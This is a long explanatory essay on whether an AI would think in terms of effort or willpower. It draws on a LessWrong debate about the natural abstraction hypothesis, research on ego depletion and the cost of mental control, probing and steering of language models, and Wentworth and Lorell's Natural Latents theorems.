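# Would an AI Think in Terms of Effort? Machine Concepts That Differ from Human Ones

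## What does it mean to say an AI thinks in its own concepts?

People sort tasks partly by how much effort they take. A tax return can be simple and still feel hard to start, and much everyday talk about work (putting things off, pushing through, giving up) relies on that feeling. An AI that does the same tasks might have no concept of effort, and might instead sort them by the amount of calculation they need, by the chance of success, or by some property for which no human language has a word. This question belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend. People usually predict what another mind will do by assuming that it uses roughly the same concepts they do, and that assumption may be wrong for an AI.

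The suggestion about effort comes from the comments under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, posted on 10 June 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Wentworth uses "delta" to mean a small difference between two people's beliefs that accounts for most of their larger disagreements once each works out the consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Wentworth's best guess at the delta between them was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds studying the same world will arrive at similar concepts. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

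Yudkowsky replied the next day with a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He expected the overlap between human concepts and an AI's internal ontology, the whole set of concepts in which it represents the world and itself, to depend on what the concepts are about. He expected a fair amount of overlap in concepts that only predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much larger differences in concepts that mix in facts about the AI's own workings.

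His example was "easy to understand". An AI might draw the boundary of that concept somewhere else, or it might not have the concept, because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. It might instead classify problems by how readily they can be solved with each of seven families of methods, or only distinguish what it can predict from what it can't. He hedged this too, since "easy to understand" is plausibly general enough that something in the AI would correspond to it. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any intended goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept for it. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about that.

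The willpower example comes from a reply to someone who asked whether the argument proves too much, since two people's brains also differ, and a phrase like "be helpful" must then mean something slightly different to each of them. The commenter answered that human brains share more or less the same architecture, while an AI would have a different one and so different concepts for thinking about itself. Where a person might think about the willpower a task requires, the AI might have concepts for power consumption or "compute threads" (streams of calculation that run side by side). The commenter added that if a human mind were copied into a computer, its concepts about itself might drift away from human ones to the extent that the simulation was imperfect and exposed details of the hardware.

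This is a guess based on architecture, and the particular examples are shaky because a language model receives text, not readings from a power meter. But the general point doesn't depend on those examples, and Stephen Fowler added that an AI will also have different sensors and actuators. That matters for the middle of Yudkowsky's scale, because what an agent can do with an object depends on what actions it can take. Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that the difference between minds is then a matter of degree, and asked how much difference is too much.

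### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky calls the concepts at the far end of his scale "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on how the thinker works. He thinks most people don't notice this dependence because they project the boundaries onto the world. For example, how clear a textbook is depends on the reader, but clarity seems to be a property of the book itself, like its weight.

Eli Tyre asked for examples of reflective and ordinary concepts. Another commenter offered "easy to understand", "appealing" and "native (according to me) representation" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ordinary. A gluon, the particle that holds quarks together, is the same thing no matter who thinks about it.

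Martin Randall objected to the example of "marriage". He pointed out that people disagree about whether a couple is married, depending on how much weight they give to religious, legal, traditional and common-law ideas of it. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while Randall would say that they were. So the concept does seem to depend on something inside the person using it.

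A reasonable reply is that once the criteria for marriage are fixed, whether the couple is married depends on vows, registers and court records, and a stranger who knew the criteria could apply them just as well. But the criteria for "easy to understand" refer to the thinker, so nobody can apply them without knowing how that thinker's understanding works.

A different commenter argued that anyone can "unroll" the supposedly reflective examples into facts about the speaker. "This proof is easy" becomes "this proof is easy for Ann", which other people can learn. The concept is then reflective when Ann uses it to steer her own work, and an ordinary predictive concept when somebody else uses it to guess what she will do next. That seems right, and it matters for effort because an AI could know very well what people find tiring without having any use for the idea in its own case. The distinction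 also matters beyond effort, since Yudkowsky counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

### How alien is "alien"?

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had drawn no such distinctions of degree. In item 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he first published in 2022, he claims that an AI doesn't think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gives part of an argument for this in item 32, where he says that words only trace a person's real thoughts and that the parts of thinking underneath never enter any dataset, so a system trained on human text has no direct access to those parts and can't simply copy them.

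Randall compared the two statements and found the contrast stark. In the older one, nothing inside the AI would translate well into human terms, while in the newer one, that depends on the concept. He was careful about inferring that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In the preamble to the list, Yudkowsky calls it a set of "individual rants" that he isn't particularly happy with, and a comment in a conversation tends to be more modest than a rant. Yudkowsky also didn't flag the comment as a change of mind. MIRI's edited version of the list, last updated in May 2025, still contains item 33 in the old wording, which is some evidence against a retraction.

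The graded version is better to work with, whichever version Yudkowsky now prefers, because it can be tested. If it is right, human concepts should fit a model's internals best for electrons, less well for actions and least well for the model itself. The graded version also matches how people differ from one another. Randall's examples were a deaf person, who will have thoughts about electrons but somewhat different ideas about possible actions, and a person with dissociative identities, who may have nothing that corresponds to another person's "myself".

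David Jilk raised another problem with the idea of a totally alien AI. If its concepts had no connection to human ones, it couldn't understand human science books. To learn about electrons, it would have to build up physics from scratch through slow experiments. Jilk argued that if an AI understands human concepts well enough to learn from the books, it can probably understand human values too, though it won't necessarily share them.

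### What counts as a concept inside a language model

The thread is about AI in general. The systems that researchers can actually examine are mostly language models, and these start from tokens: words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token in its input and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer does two things at every position in the text. It brings in information from earlier positions (a step called attention), and it transforms what has accumulated at that position through a small network. It adds both results to the running list:

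$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{attention result} + \text{network result}$$

The list $h$ at a given layer and position is an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. The model uses the activation at the last layer and last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

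The numbers inside a network don't come with labels such as "apple" or "difficult", so a researcher needs a rule for when a pattern among them counts as a concept. In an interview published by Brown University (2024), a researcher who studies these systems says the main condition is that the structure plays a causal role, with connections to some inputs and outputs and not to others. The structure could be a subset of the network's weights, an operation over those weights, or some geometric pattern. Only if it met this condition would the researcher start to call it "meaning" and ask whether the model knows what "apple" means.

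In the rest of this report, a concept in a model is a distinction that the model's internal states encode and that changes what the model does, whether or not people have a word for it. Showing that the internal states encode a distinction takes different evidence from showing that the distinction changes what the model does.

Take the first half, that the internal states carry the distinction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents how hard a maths problem is for schoolchildren. She collects a few thousand problems with known pass rates, runs the model on each, and records the activation $h$ at the problem's last token. Then she looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

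$$w \cdot h + b \approx \text{pass rate}$$

and checks the formula on problems she had held back. This simple predictor is a probe. If it works, information that predicts the pass rate is present in the activations. It may still be the wrong information: long problems tend to be harder, and the probe may have picked up length. And even if it did pick up difficulty, the model's later layers may make no use of it.

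Steering goes after the second half. The researcher takes a direction $v$ in the space of activations, often the one her probe found, and adds some multiple of it while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The remaining layers then run on the altered activation. If $v$ represents difficulty and the model uses it, an easy problem should now produce the behaviour typical of a hard one, such as longer working or more checking. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the researcher may have altered the wrong layer. A large enough change in any direction will disturb the model's output, so she also needs to test changes of the same size in random directions. If $v$ produces the predicted behaviour and the random directions don't, that is good evidence that the model uses the information, which even a very accurate probe can't show on its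 own.

Wentworth's toy example, an AI that models the entire world as quantum fields, shows why both halves of the definition are needed. The AI's simulation includes tired people, but its thinking never uses the category "tired person". A commenter objected that such an AI would surely switch to human-level models to answer a school physics question, just as graduate physicists still do mechanics without relativity. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that it wouldn't have to, because it could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker might make and then produce the sounds that would achieve its goal.

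He doesn't expect real systems to work like this. In such a system, a sufficiently elaborate program could extract "tired person" from those quantum fields, but that wouldn't show that the AI has the concept, because the program would be constructing it. This is why researchers keep probes simple. Steering would have no compact internal variable for tiredness to change.

### Three claims about effort

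"An AI wouldn't think in terms of effort" can mean at least three things, and the thread slides between them.

Saying that an AI thinks in its own concepts can mean that it lacks a particular human concept altogether. Yudkowsky suggested this about "easy to understand". The claim is hard to establish, because a failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked at the wrong layer or that the model stores the information in a form the probe can't read. It is much easier to refute, since that would take only one working probe, followed by one steering experiment that changes behaviour as predicted.

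Another possibility is that the AI has the concept but doesn't apply it to itself. Wentworth took roughly this position when he returned to the thread about a year and a half later. He wrote that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident of this and would still expect an AI to use the concept very differently than people do. Lucius Bushnaq had made a related argument about the values people profess but don't live by. People use those values to model themselves, and their self-models affect what they do, so a good predictor of people needs to represent those values. The argument also applies to willpower. Whatever willpower really is, people act on their beliefs about it, so representing those beliefs should help a model predict human writing. A researcher could support this version of the claim by finding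 a direction that changes what the model predicts about a tired student but doesn't change how the model works on its own problems.

The remaining possibility is that the AI has a concept that people lack. Yudkowsky's seven kinds of yieldingness would be an example, if they existed. An ordinary probe is little help in finding such a concept, because someone has to choose the quantity it should predict, and so must already have thought of it.

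The willpower comment combines the first claim, that the AI has no notion of willpower, with the last, that it has compute threads instead. Either could be true without the other. A model could represent human effort in detail when it predicts people, but use a quite different quantity, with or without a human name, to decide how long to work on a problem. A probe that reads human difficulty from the model's activations would then be accurate but reveal nothing about that other quantity.

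## What does willpower do in human thinking, and what could take its place in a machine?

The word "willpower" describes two functions. One is weighing the effort of sustained mental work against its benefit. Someone doing a tax return feels a strain that grows as the evening goes on, until it outweighs the benefit of finishing tonight. The other is settling conflicts between an impulse and a plan, as when a friend offers a cigarette to someone who has given up smoking. Saying no takes a second and hardly any thought, but people still say it takes willpower.

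Psychologists often treat the functions of willpower together. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists concentrating on complex problems, repressing urges and running at an uncomfortable pace together as effortful tasks. For a machine, it's better to consider these functions separately, because it could have a mechanism for one but not another.

### Willpower as a fuel

The best-known theory traces both jobs to one resource that runs down with use. In the first experiment in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998), some people had to eat radishes while they could see tempting chocolates. Afterwards they gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who hadn't had to control what they ate. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions later solved fewer anagrams. Resisting chocolate involves a conflict between impulse and plan, while sticking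 with a puzzle is sustained work. If doing the first leaves people worse at the second, both probably draw on the same resource.

The evidence that using willpower depletes it has weakened a great deal. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own meta-analysis of published studies had found an effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the averages of the depleted group and the comparison group, measured in standard deviations. This means that the average person in the depleted group does worse than roughly 73% of the comparison group. But a later meta-analysis by another team found signs of bias in the small studies, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

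Hagger and Chatzisarantis then ran a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, reported in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, and the effect did not appear. Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the depleting task was too weak. In the original task, people first got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to override the habit under more complicated rules. Dang argued that the replication kept the complicated rules but left out the step that formed the habit.

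A larger test addressed much of this objection. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) included 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and used tasks that experts on depletion had helped to choose. In 20 of the laboratories, everyone first crossed out every "e" on a page, which gave them a habit to override, and later worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles. In the other 16, people wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions, such as a ban on certain letters, and then answered estimation questions that they couldn't solve by rule or from memory.

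The planned analysis gave d = 0.06, which wasn't statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely under no effect than under an effect of around 0.30, the researchers' alternative hypothesis. That analysis left out 1,068 people, about 30% of the sample, for reasons such as making too many errors on the letter task or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, although the data then favoured neither hypothesis. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, dispute that the study settles the question. They may be right, but even the larger estimate is only about an eighth of 0.62.

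People do find some tasks tiring, and in an exploratory analysis Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among those who reported more fatigue. But the idea that willpower is a limited supply that runs out has lost support. Much everyday talk about willpower relies on that idea, so the ordinary concept may be a poor description of the human mind, let alone a machine's.

### The price of sustained thought

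If nothing runs out, something else must explain why hard thinking feels like using something up. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) note that certain mental mechanisms can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for a tax return means not using them for anything else, so the opportunity cost of the tax return is the value of the best alternative. They propose that people experience the result of this calculation as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to apply those mechanisms to something better.

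People always have an alternative to working on a task, because they can daydream. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort during simulated workdays, explains that a harder memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it has a higher opportunity cost and should feel more effortful. It also explains that when the reward is fixed, each further hour makes the work less worthwhile, so people should start to put in less effort even though they haven't used anything up.

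The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a similar view in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised 2026), and adds figures on energy. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and concentrating adds at most a small fraction of that. Running takes roughly 200 watts of mechanical power and produces another 600 watts of heat. Byrnes estimates that five seconds of hard thinking probably uses less energy than scratching your nose. If so, energy use can't be what makes thinking feel effortful. This weakens a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that an AI might think about power consumption where a person thinks about willpower, since people don't seem to track their brains' power consumption.

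*When do we experience effort?* rejects cost-based accounts of effort. It does credit them with covering both physical and mental effort, since a signal of cost could warn of bodily damage as well as a missed opportunity.

A second group of researchers turned the weighing of costs and benefits into a formula. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, were trying to explain a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which becomes active when a task demands control. Their standard illustration is the Stroop task, where someone sees the word GREEN printed in red and has to name the colour of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour needs a "control signal" that strengthens the right response. The person (or the person's brain) has to choose what the signal should favour and how strong to make it. They define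 the expected value of control, or EVC, as

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal},\text{state})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i\mid \text{signal},\text{state})\,\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i)-\text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

The state is the current situation, including how hard the task is. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, such as a right answer or an error, and weights the value of each by its probability. The last term, the cost of control, rises with the strength of the signal. On this account, the brain picks the signal with the highest total.

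Suppose that a correct answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. A weak signal gives a 70% chance of being right and costs 1 point, so its EVC is 7 − 1 = 6. A strong signal gives 95% and costs 4, so its EVC is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. It isn't worth trying harder. If a correct answer is worth 20 points, the weak signal comes to 13 and the strong one to 15, and now it is. (These numbers are invented, but Shenhav and colleagues predict this kind of shift.)

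Outcomes also matter for what they lead to. The value of an outcome therefore includes the best that the person can do from there:

$$\text{Value}(\text{outcome})=\text{ImmediateReward}(\text{outcome})+\gamma\max_i \text{EVC}(\text{signal}_i,\text{outcome})$$

The discount factor γ lies between zero and one and sets how much future rewards count. When γ is near zero, the work of filing a tax return outweighs the refund, because the refund arrives later.

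There is decent evidence that people weigh effort against reward in this way. They avoid tasks that demand control, and will sometimes give up a reward to do so. In the two studies in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected both a high reward and a high chance that trying harder would earn it. So people already consider the chance of success when deciding how hard to try, even though it might look like something a machine would use in place of effort.

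Researchers recorded from single neurons in the brain region during surgery on it and found that the neurons fired according to how much conflict a trial contained. People normally handle a conflicting trial faster if the previous trial was also conflicting, presumably because they have already increased control. This adjustment disappeared after the operation. Together, these findings come close to the standard of evidence that researchers aim for when they combine probing and steering in a language model.

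Shenhav and colleagues take it as given that control is costly, and the formula doesn't specify why. Opportunity cost is one possible explanation. This openness is useful when applying the formula to a machine, because the last term could be a price per token or a delay. Such a machine would have something that did the first job of willpower without any feeling of strain.

### Impulse against plan

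The same formula can cover the second job. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* applies it to habits that conflict with goals. Control overrides a habit when the habit wouldn't get the desired outcome and the gain justifies using control. This explanation doesn't require a little person inside the head to overrule the habit.

People do tend to imagine such a little person. In an earlier post in his series, *The Active Self*, Byrnes describes an inner agent that makes decisions, a concept most of his readers will have. They treat some motives as this agent's own desires and others as urges that intrude from outside, although the same brain produces both. He thinks the brain builds an intuitive self-model to predict itself, and that the Active Self is a part of this model that doesn't really correspond to anything in the brain.

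Byrnes describes getting out of bed by willpower as a competition between two appealing thoughts, "myself getting up and catching the train" and the softness of the pillow. Both can set off planning, but the first has an advantage because elaborate plans involve thinking about oneself. The plan to stay in bed loses its appeal once the person thinks "here I am, missing my train". The plan to get up stays appealing, so the person can support it with tricks for managing attention, such as promising themselves a coffee at the station. Willpower is the simplest of these tricks. The person keeps their attention so firmly on getting up that the thought of the pillow can't displace it.

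This would always work if holding attention were never unpleasant. Byrnes hypothesizes that people have an innate drive against it, so that the more firmly they hold a thought in place, the more unpleasant it becomes. He argues that such a drive could have evolved because stray thoughts are sometimes useful, and blocking them means losing that benefit. He says he doesn't know of any experiment that has looked for the brain signal involved. If he is right, the first job limits the second, because willpower fails when the unpleasantness of holding attention outweighs the appeal of the plan. That would also explain why people use one word for both.

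He also describes people who get by without the concept. Some people who meditate a great deal report that they have lost any sense of making decisions and feel that life is simply unfolding, yet many of them were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. If their reports are accurate, a mind can settle conflicts between impulses and plans without picturing an agent who does the settling, and a machine might too.

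Scott Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a related account, in which the "I" of willpower is the mind's planning module. This module makes long-term plans and has to compete with instincts that evolution installed at a lower level. Which one controls behavior depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has been more successful in the past. Alexander says he doesn't know how true this is, and the boundary between instinct and planning is surely messier. An advantage of the account is that it could apply to anything that acquires reflexes before it learns to plan.

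### What is scarce for a language model

A language model's work comes in tokens. In a dense model, which uses all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model with 7 billion parameters therefore spends about 14 billion operations on each token, and the total for $n$ tokens is

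$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times 7\,\text{billion} \times n$$

An exchange of 1,000 tokens costs about 14 trillion operations, and one of 20,000 tokens about 280 trillion.

Long contexts take extra computation because the attention step at each position draws on all the earlier ones. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a common shape at this size, this adds about 524,000 operations for every pair of a token and an earlier token. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds about 0.26 trillion operations, an increase of under 2%. Over 20,000 tokens, it adds about 105 trillion, more than a third on top of the 280 trillion.

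The number of operations a standard dense model performs for each token doesn't depend on what the text is about. At the same position, the word "the" takes as many operations as a token in the decisive step of a proof. A person can concentrate harder on one difficult sentence, but the model can't apply extra operations to one difficult token. It can only do more computation by writing more tokens, which is one reason reasoning models produce such long chains of thought.

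Whether computing resources are scarce depends on the setting. The company that runs the model pays for the chips and electricity. The model has no more pleasant activity to return to, and while one copy works on a tax return, another can do something else. But each run has a context window and usually a cap on the length of the answer, so tokens used on one approach to a problem aren't available for another. This is an opportunity cost in much the same sense that Kurzban and colleagues use the term, and it's the best reason to expect that something in a machine would serve willpower's first function. The reason is weak if runs almost never reach those limits.

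### What the network can register

A model can only have a concept of its current resource use if some information about it reaches the network. Electricity is the clearest case where none does. If the same model processes the same text on two chips, one of which uses twice as much power as the other, every activation will be identical apart from small rounding differences. A probe therefore can't detect the power use, and the model can't behave differently because of it. The same is true of time, since the activations don't depend on whether a token took ten milliseconds or ten seconds to compute.

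Software can give a model a meter reading or the time by writing it into the prompt, where it is text like any other. A model can also learn from its training data that long computations use a lot of electricity, and could estimate its own use from the length of its answer. But that estimate would be an inference from general knowledge, like a person's estimate of how many calories they have burned.

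Language models do have information about token position. Without it, the attention step couldn't tell what order the earlier tokens came in, so designers build it into the network, often by adding it to the activations or by adjusting how attention compares two tokens. Later layers can use it to work out roughly how far along the text is. If the prompt also states a budget, such as "answer in under 2,000 tokens", the model has enough information to work out how many tokens are left, which is about the closest thing a language model has to a fuel gauge. But a model may not combine the two, and finding out whether it does takes measurement.

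Training can also make a model act as if tokens were expensive when nothing inside it represents the expense. Suppose that developers score each answer by

$$\text{score}=\text{value of the answer}-\lambda\times\text{tokens}$$

where λ is a small price that they choose. This looks a lot like the formula of Shenhav and colleagues with a different cost term. Training on this score favours parameters that produce shorter answers, and the result may be no more than a habit of being brief. Byrnes's hypothesis about people has the same structure: evolution charges for attention, and people feel the charge without knowing the reason for it. Telling such a habit apart from a concept of token cost would take both a probe and a steering experiment.

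### Does anything in a machine do the second job?

Alexander thinks that future AIs may suffer from weakness of will. Training first gives an AI quick reflexes for its task. Later, some of these may combine into a planner that pursues goals. At first the planner is worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system learns to rely on the reflexes. With enough training it should come to favour the planner, but the reflexes could still override the planner in some situations. Many stories about AI risk assume a single-minded machine, but Alexander thinks weak-willed ones may come first.

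This is speculation, and it depends on planners arising in that order. A more modest version of the second job needs no planner. The Stroop model that Shenhav and colleagues describe is a small neural network. It has strong connections from the written word to speech, weaker ones from the colour to speech, and a unit for the current task that boosts the weaker path. Suppose a language model is told to write a story without using the word "the". Its training strongly favours "the" in many places, and the instruction works against it. Both influences feed into the same activation, and the final probabilities reflect their combined effect. If the model follows the instruction, something in it has resolved a conflict between a habit and a goal.

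For people, a stronger control signal takes more effort and feels more unpleasant. A standard transformer seems to have no equivalent. Attention to the instruction takes some attention away from other tokens, but nothing makes that unpleasant, and no built-in drive works against it.

A model also can't get tired in the way the fuel theory describes, since its parameters stay the same throughout a run. If it avoids "the" for fifty paragraphs and then uses it in the fifty-first, the cause must be the accumulated text or the randomness of sampling. Putting the instruction into a fresh context returns the model to its starting state. Nothing in this mechanism requires the model to treat the instruction as its own wish and the habit as something foreign, which is the part of willpower that Byrnes traces to people's picture of themselves.

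### Three tasks

The following example and its numbers are invented. The operation counts are for the 7-billion-parameter model above and leave out the extra operations needed for attention.

| Task | For a person | Tokens | Operations | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread 400 pages | tedious, about 40 hours | 170,000 | 2,380 trillion | 99% |
| Solve an olympiad problem | very hard, about 90 minutes | 8,000 | 112 trillion | 80% |
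| Count the letters in a long word | easy, a few seconds | 50 | 0.7 trillion | 60% |

Proofreading takes the most human willpower, because it means a week of tedium. Most people would still call the olympiad problem the hardest, so even the human ranking depends on what one means by effort. Proofreading also uses the most tokens, followed by the olympiad problem and then the letter puzzle. The order reverses when the tasks are ranked by risk of failure, which is highest for the letter puzzle.

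Ranking these tasks by willpower gives the same order as ranking them by tokens. If an AI left the proofreading until last, someone watching might conclude that it found the work tedious, when it was only avoiding long jobs. A fourth task would help separate the two explanations. An overdue apology might take 200 tokens and be almost certain to turn out fine, but people put off such apologies for weeks. An AI that sorted tasks by tokens would treat the apology like any other 200-token note.

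An AI could also combine the two machine quantities. Say that each token costs 0.0001 points and each failure costs a fixed penalty:

$$\text{expected cost}=0.0001\times\text{tokens}+\text{penalty}\times(1-\text{chance of success})$$

With a penalty of 1 point, proofreading comes to about 17 points, the olympiad problem to 1 and the letter puzzle to 0.4. With a penalty of 100 points, the same tasks come to 18, about 21 and 40. The letter puzzle goes from the lowest total to the highest, although the work hasn't changed. Someone who assumed the AI had one fixed sense of how much effort each task takes would get one of those two cases wrong.

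## Why would a machine's concepts match ours, and why might they not?

Someone who assumes that an AI sorts tasks by effort will sometimes guess wrong about which task it leaves until last. How often such guesses fail depends on where concepts come from. Very different minds that study the same world should end up with similar concepts if concepts come mostly from the world. But if concepts come mostly from how a mind works inside, the fact that people understand each other is weak evidence that they will understand machines.

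In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. For instance, a sled contains an enormous number of atoms, but a few numbers are enough to predict its speed. The second is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same ones. One claim could be true and another false, since every advanced AI might settle on the same summaries while people use different ones.

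A box of gas illustrates why different minds might use the same concepts. Suppose the task is to predict how fast one molecule will be moving in an hour. A mind with enough computing power could work this out if it knew the exact starting position and speed of every molecule. For any other mind, collisions magnify the smallest error until almost everything it knew about the starting state is useless. Only the average energy per molecule remains useful, because it gives the range of likely speeds. A somewhat cleverer mind would do no better, since no better summary exists short of a perfect simulation. So a physicist and a far more capable AI should both end up using energy. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are also, at least to a small degree, concepts that different minds would find useful for prediction.

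This argument is about gases, and applying it to minds requires another step. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth treats abstraction as mostly a fact about the structure of the world. It is a further, substantive claim that evolution or training will select minds whose internal organization reflects that structure.

He also describes the bacterium *E. coli*, and although he does so for another purpose, it is a good small example of the claim. The cell attaches phosphate groups to a molecule on its surface when it senses sugar, removes them at a regular rate, and adapts if the concentration stays high, so the number of phosphate groups is high when sugar is increasing and low when it is decreasing. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when it falls. A chemist and a bacterium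 have almost no machinery in common, but each has an internal state that tracks whether the sugar is increasing and that changes what they do next. The match covers only that quantity, and the bacterium has no use for the rest of what a chemist knows about sugar.

### When one mind's concept determines another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that would guarantee a match. They imagine two minds, Alice and Bob, who both predict a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature behind two thermometer readings. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but their latent variables may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, so that anyone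 who knew his could work out hers.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable $\Lambda$ has the property of mediation if the observations are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

So if you know $\Lambda$, seeing $X_1$ tells you nothing further about $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda'$ has the property of redundancy if either observation is enough to work it out:

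$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch that shows the bike.

The central theorem is that a variable with mediation determines any variable with redundancy. For the exact case, suppose Bob's variable has mediation, Alice's has redundancy, and Bob's is held at one value. The two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are then independent, so a reading of Alice's variable from one is independent of a reading from the other. But because of redundancy, the two readings always agree. Independent readings can always agree only if there is just one value they can take. If Alice's variable still had an even chance of being "red" or "blue", for example, they would disagree half the time. So each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

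Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. If Alice uses a natural latent, any mediating variable Bob might choose determines hers. If Bob also uses a natural latent, their variables determine each other, so they contain the same information under different names.

They also prove that Alice needs both properties to have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of $X_1$ as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially because once you know $X_1$, there is nothing more to learn about it. For Bob's variable to determine Alice's in this case, hers must be readable from $X_1$ alone. The same argument with $X_2$ shows that hers must also be readable from $X_2$ alone, which completes the redundancy condition.

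### Two runs of a coin

Suppose that Alice and Bob watch two runs of 1,000 flips of a coin, and that at the start they consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob thinks in terms of the coin's exact chance of heads. Alice only thinks about whether the first run came out mostly heads or mostly tails. (Wentworth and Lorell tell this with one person, who calculates the median of each run, which comes to the same thing.)

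Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once he knows the bias. Alice's variable nearly satisfies redundancy. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will practically never give more tails than heads in 1,000 flips, so the two runs give the same answer. But a 52% coin gives more tails about one time in ten, and with a fair coin the two runs disagree about half the time.

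Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who has seen only the second run is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. In those cases the uncertainty is about a full bit, and in the others it is almost nothing, which gives an average of about 0.06. The theorem then limits how uncertain Alice's variable can be for someone who knows Bob's:

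$$\text{uncertainty}\le\text{mediation error}+2\times\text{redundancy error}=0+2\times0.058\approx0.12\ \text{bits}$$

So Bob can recover Alice's category almost perfectly, but she can't recover his, because "mostly heads" is compatible with both a 60% coin and a 90% coin. Her category also fails mediation. Even if she knows the first run came out mostly heads, learning that it contained 900 heads would still help her predict the second. For translation to work in both directions, she would need a finer category, such as the bias to the nearest few per cent, and she would still have to accept some error.

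This is a real result, but an AI can have a variable that determines a human concept without using that concept. Wentworth's quantum-field AI has a latent variable that determines whether a person is tired, but it never uses that category, and the function from its variable to the human one could be enormously long. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says this is the more realistic way for natural abstraction to fail: human concepts would have a translation in the AI's internal language, but it would be long.

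Wentworth and Lorell have intuitive reasons, though not theorems, for expecting minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, which suits a system that can pass only limited information from what it sees to what it predicts. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Both conditions plausibly hold for a language model, which has to fit what it needs into activations of limited size and reads text in which any one sentence may be wrong.

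### How far does the mathematics reach?

One researcher who had worked on similar ideas at MIRI, and who shares the hope behind the hypothesis, tried to follow Wentworth's earlier mathematics and was unimpressed. The researcher's main objection was that a key theorem held only for infinitely many variables. The world has finitely many windows, so the theorem implied nothing about the concept "window". The researcher also worried that the proposal was circular, since it seemed to define a window by what you could infer about it from other windows.

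*Natural Latents* addresses the complaint about infinity, because its theorems work with as few as two observations and include explicit error bounds. I don't think it addresses windows, though.

It works through a coin example and describes a gas, a die and a slow-changing process, but it doesn't calculate the errors for an everyday object. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

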